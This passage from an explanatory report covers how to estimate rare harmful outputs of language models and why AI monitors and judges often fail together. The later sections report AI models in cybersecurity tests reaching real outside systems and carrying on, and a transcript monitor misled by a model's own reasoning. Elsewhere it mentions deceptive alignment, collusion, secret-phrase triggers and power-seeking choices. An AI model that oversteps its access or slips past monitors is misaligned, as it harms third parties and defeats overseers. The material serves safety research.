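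Jones and colleagues then look only at the riskiest prompts. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. According to extreme value theory, under fairly general conditions the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *p* for the riskiest prompt by a constant factor.

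Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The chance has risen from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by two-thirds.

| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest prompt | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
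| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A test that sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have found nothing.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on Anthropic models from 2024, prompting them for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000 requests.

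The forecasts for the riskiest prompt were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The first method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. If both figures cover the same set of forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these errors concern tiny probabilities, where even a large ratio is a small absolute difference. The first method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the simpler one.

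Results were better in a smaller experiment closer to real misuse. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and checked them for a keyword that a useful answer would contain, instead of calculating the probability of one fixed sentence. The average error was a factor of about 1.5. Three times out of four, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

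Jones and colleagues also forecast how system prompts might lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. Their forecasts were off by about 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 when no system prompt in the sample had made the bad choice the more likely one. The model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent.

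Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests means extrapolating by a factor of a million, while the longest forecast in these experiments covered a factor of 5,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far but have not tested this. Butler and Finelli's reliability growth curves depended on a similar assumption, that a pattern seen among common failures continues among very rare ones. That assumption would be false for a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular secret phrase, because ordinary prompts would produce no near misses from which to predict the failure.

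The experiments also drew test prompts and later prompts from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when attackers adapt to the model or users apply it in new settings.

### Making rare failures common

Researchers can also deliberately make failures more frequent and then correct for the increase, a method called importance sampling. Suppose they modify a model to make it less safe, and the modified version gives 50 harmful answers in 10,000 tries. If the original model was 1,000 times less likely to produce each of those answers, each counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate for the original is then 0.05 failures in 10,000 tries, or one in 200,000. At that rate, 10,000 tries with the original model would have a 95 percent chance of showing no failures.

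Wu and Hilton studied a much simpler problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025, first published in 2024). They tested methods for estimating how often small language models, given random inputs, would pick a chosen target as the most likely next word or piece of a word. The targets came up between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. To learn the true rates, they ran each model on about 4 billion inputs.

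They both worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains the two kinds of method they compared. Importance sampling favoured inputs that made the target more likely. Activation extrapolation recorded the numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs, fitted a simple probability distribution to them, and calculated how often that distribution would produce the target. Both methods did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

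ARC is interested in the problem because the usual remedy for bad behaviour, finding inputs that cause it and training the model on them, works only for inputs that someone finds. A good estimate of the total probability of failure could include inputs that nobody has found, and developers could train the model to lower that estimate. Estimating how often a small model will produce a particular word is still far from estimating how often a large one will help with a cyberattack.

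Researchers have since studied complete answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to the answers a model might give to a fixed prompt, using deliberately unsafe versions of the model as in the example above. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method from statistical physics and computational chemistry, where researchers need to simulate very rare events. The method makes a series of random changes to an answer and accepts or rejects each one by a rule that steers the search towards the rare behaviour. Because the researchers know the rule, they can correct for the steering.

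Importance sampling depends on the modified model failing in the same ways as the original. If the modified, unsafe model nearly always gives harmful advice in plain English, while the original is more likely to hide it in computer code, few of the samples will contain the original's typical failures. The estimates will still be correct on average over many repetitions, but most of them will be too low. Researchers can check for this by comparing estimates with direct counts, but only for failures common enough to count.

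## Do AI models that check other AI models fail separately?

Tests cannot rule out rare failures in an AI model, so developers also filter its inputs and outputs, and often have a second AI model monitor it. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* calls this defence in depth, meaning that if one safeguard fails, the others may still succeed. It compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the other slices may cover. According to the report, all current techniques are flawed, but layering them can offer much stronger protection.

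How much safer it is to combine techniques depends on how often they fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one technique that has a 1 in 100 chance of failing with ten techniques that each have a 1 in 10 chance. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, it is still 1 in 10. With a beta factor of 5 percent, as in the earlier example of physical equipment, all ten would fail together about once in 200 times, only half as often as the single technique fails.

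### Techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI models behave as intended, and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each one. The conditions are:

- developers being unwilling to accept the technique's cost
- extreme or sudden jumps in AI capability
- models that learn early in training to fake good behaviour
- AI systems that collude with each other
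- narrow training, for example on insecure code, that causes bad behaviour in many other areas
- tasks where judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
- good behaviour in training that does not carry over to new situations.

Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training methods. They train a model on people's ratings of its answers, on another AI model's ratings, or on answers from a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to every listed condition except cost and collusion. Training on people's ratings is vulnerable to only those five conditions, so adding the other two techniques doesn't remove any of the conditions that defeat it.

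Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, have much less overlap in the conditions that make them fail. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, both fail under only one shared condition, which is that good behaviour does not carry over to new situations.

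Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and it is based on reasoning rather than experiments. They know of no highly capable general model that developers have trained with debate. They also contradict themselves about iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI models. They mark it as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Even a correct table would show only which conditions could defeat each technique, not how likely those conditions are, so nobody could use it to calculate the probability that several techniques fail together.

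### The same wrong answers

Researchers can measure shared errors directly when questions have known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Question set | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
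|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but on Helm, accuracy had a larger effect. Coming from the same company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

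In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models give more similar answers. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions even if their errors are independent, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The remaining agreement rose with capability, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

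Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of this trend. If the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error, and this will happen more often among accurate models. But wrong keys would not explain why similarity also affects how models judge each other.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model 67 percent. But on the multiple-choice version, the Llama model did better, scoring 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41. According to Kim and colleagues, this can happen because a judge that holds the same mistaken belief as the model it is checking will mark the wrong answer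 as correct.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Developers sometimes use a panel of AI judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

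The effective number of votes in a panel of *k* judges is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

where *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If the errors are independent, *φ* is zero and nine judges provide nine votes. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would provide more than about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0 percent of items, and its best member on 71.8 percent. If the judges had erred independently, the panel would have been right on about 94 percent. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them, compared with about 0.02 percent expected from independent errors.

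The questions were hard, and some had no clear answer, so a judge that disagreed with most people was not always wrong. But on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel still provided only about 2.7 votes. Kohli also tested the panel on choosing the better of two responses. The panel got 92.7 percent right, but its best member got 95.5 percent, and the nine judges again provided about two votes.

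Using one judge from each company lowered the figure to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step had a similar effect. As with the AI-written programs that voted on their answers, the best single model often did better than a vote, provided someone could identify that model.

### How often both models are wrong

An overseer needs to know how often the model and its checker will be wrong at the same time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate this from three numbers. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is

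*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The second term is a covariance, as in Littlewood and Miller's formula. It equals the correlation between the two errors multiplied by both of their standard deviations, each of which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other accepts 5 percent. If their errors were independent, 0.5 percent of false claims would get past both. A correlation of 0.25 adds 0.25 × √(0.09 × 0.0475), or about 1.6 percentage points, for a total of 2.1 percent. This modest-looking correlation makes joint errors about four times as common. The joint rate can be at most 5 percent, which happens when the first model accepts every false claim the better model accepts, and the correlation is then about 0.69.

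Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on five datasets of true and false claims. Most of their results come from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, choosing two models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share that both accepted rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

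Under the formula, the change was small because correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, so reducing it by about a quarter lowered the joint error rate by about one percentage point. Differences in accuracy between models could easily outweigh that. Two of the families contained only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average, which made the pairs from different families look worse. Without those two models, the joint error rate still fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent on the first probe and did not change on the second. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so model family is a poor guide to which pair will work well.

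Correlation matters far more when errors are rare. The next table shows the formula's results for two equally accurate models, using the average correlations from the first probe.

| Each model is wrong | Both wrong, if independent | Different families (*ρ* = 0.26) | Same family (*ρ* = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 24 |
| 1 time in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 270 |
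| 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 2,800 |

In the last row, correlation works almost exactly like the beta factor for physical equipment. Adding a second model from another family makes the system about four times as reliable, instead of a thousand times as reliable. The lower rows assume that correlations measured among common errors also hold for rare ones, but the correlations among rare errors could be higher or lower.

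In these experiments, two models judged the same fixed claims. A monitor has a different task, checking another model's work, so its errors may be less closely related to that model's. The models tested are also older than the ones developers now use as monitors. If errors still become more similar as models improve, newer pairs will have higher correlations than those in the table.

### A test that was not isolated

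In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The same partner had built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The incidents had a common cause to the extent that the error affected several layers at once. It removed both the isolation and the justification for running the tests without Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Developers leave those safeguards off in such tests because they would block much of the legitimate work. The error also made the instructions false, so the models started from a wrong premise.

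But the configuration error only partly explains how the models behaved. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised its target as a real company and carried on, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 with stronger signs that its surroundings were real, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. If the false instructions had been the only problem, weaker evidence should have been enough to stop it. Anthropic therefore counts the models' reckless behaviour, which its checks before release had not revealed, as a second failure alongside the configuration error.

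Multiplying the probability that the isolation fails by the probability that the model's judgement fails requires care, because the judgement is needed most when the isolation has already failed. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs of this kind. Most of those transcripts did not come from cybersecurity tests with an open connection, so one in 69 million is not the rate at which a model's judgement fails in such tests. In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent. These figures are probably too high for ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but they show that the probability of a failure of judgement once the isolation has failed can be far from the average.

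Anthropic then checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One monitor uses another Claude model, Opus 4.8, to review transcripts afterwards. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

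This is a clearer case of a common cause, because the mistaken account that accompanied the behaviour also misled the monitor that was supposed to detect it. But hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not always help. In the incident involving an unreleased research model, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had described it in its reasoning. Running the monitor once with the reasoning and once without it would probably have caught all three incidents.

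### Making the checks more separate

Giving each check different evidence can reduce shared failures. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of safety for AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends safeguards with partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or learned component cannot defeat every layer. In the Anthropic tests, a separate program that tried to reach an outside address before each run could have detected the open connection without relying on the instructions or any model's reasoning.

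Checks that do not use AI can also fail differently from AI models. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that models from different companies often learn from much of the same public text and code. Mathematical proofs and programs that look for faults by fixed rules do not share that training, so they can restore independence for the types of fault they cover. They cannot tell whether the specification describes the right behavior. A person can judge that, but Ghanem warns that someone who reads the AI's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer an independent check.

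Fixed rules that fail independently of an AI judge but miss many cases may still be less useful than a second AI judge. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tested checks on the actions of AI agents. A set of fixed rules missed 52.9 percent of cases in an external test set, while three AI judges were right between 83.6 and 85.2 percent of the time. If an AI judge misses 15 percent of dangerous actions, adding these rules would reduce the misses to 7.9 percent, assuming the rules fail independently of the judge. Adding a second AI judge that also misses 15 percent would reduce them to 5.6 percent, even if the two judges' misses had a correlation of 0.26. Independent rules would have to miss less than about 37 percent of cases to do better than that second judge.

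More accurate checkers help even if they share more of their errors. Suppose two models each have an error rate of 10 percent and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, so both are wrong 3.3 percent of the time. If better models halve the error rate, the correlation would have to rise to about 0.65 to cancel the gain. Gorbett and colleagues found this effect when comparing probes with the models' written answers. With each model set to accept the same share of claims under both methods, probes reduced joint acceptance of false claims from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater accuracy, because the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

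Developers can't use Littlewood and Rushby's rule for simple monitors when the monitor is a large AI model, because nobody can plausibly claim that such a model is free of faults. They have to measure how often the monitor misses the other model's errors instead.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those both also accept the true one. The method detects the errors in those 6 pairs but cannot detect the other 4, because consistent wrong answers look the same as consistent right ones.

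When developers know which answers are wrong, Ghanem suggests comparing how often a checker misses mistakes made by the model it checks with how often it misses mistakes from an independent source. If it misses 20 percent of the model's mistakes but only 5 percent of the others, joint failures are four times as common as independence would predict. A checker that catches most planted errors may therefore miss many more of the model's own. By the rule of three, the checker would have to catch all of about 300 of the model's own mistakes to show with 95 percent confidence that it misses no more than 1 percent of them.
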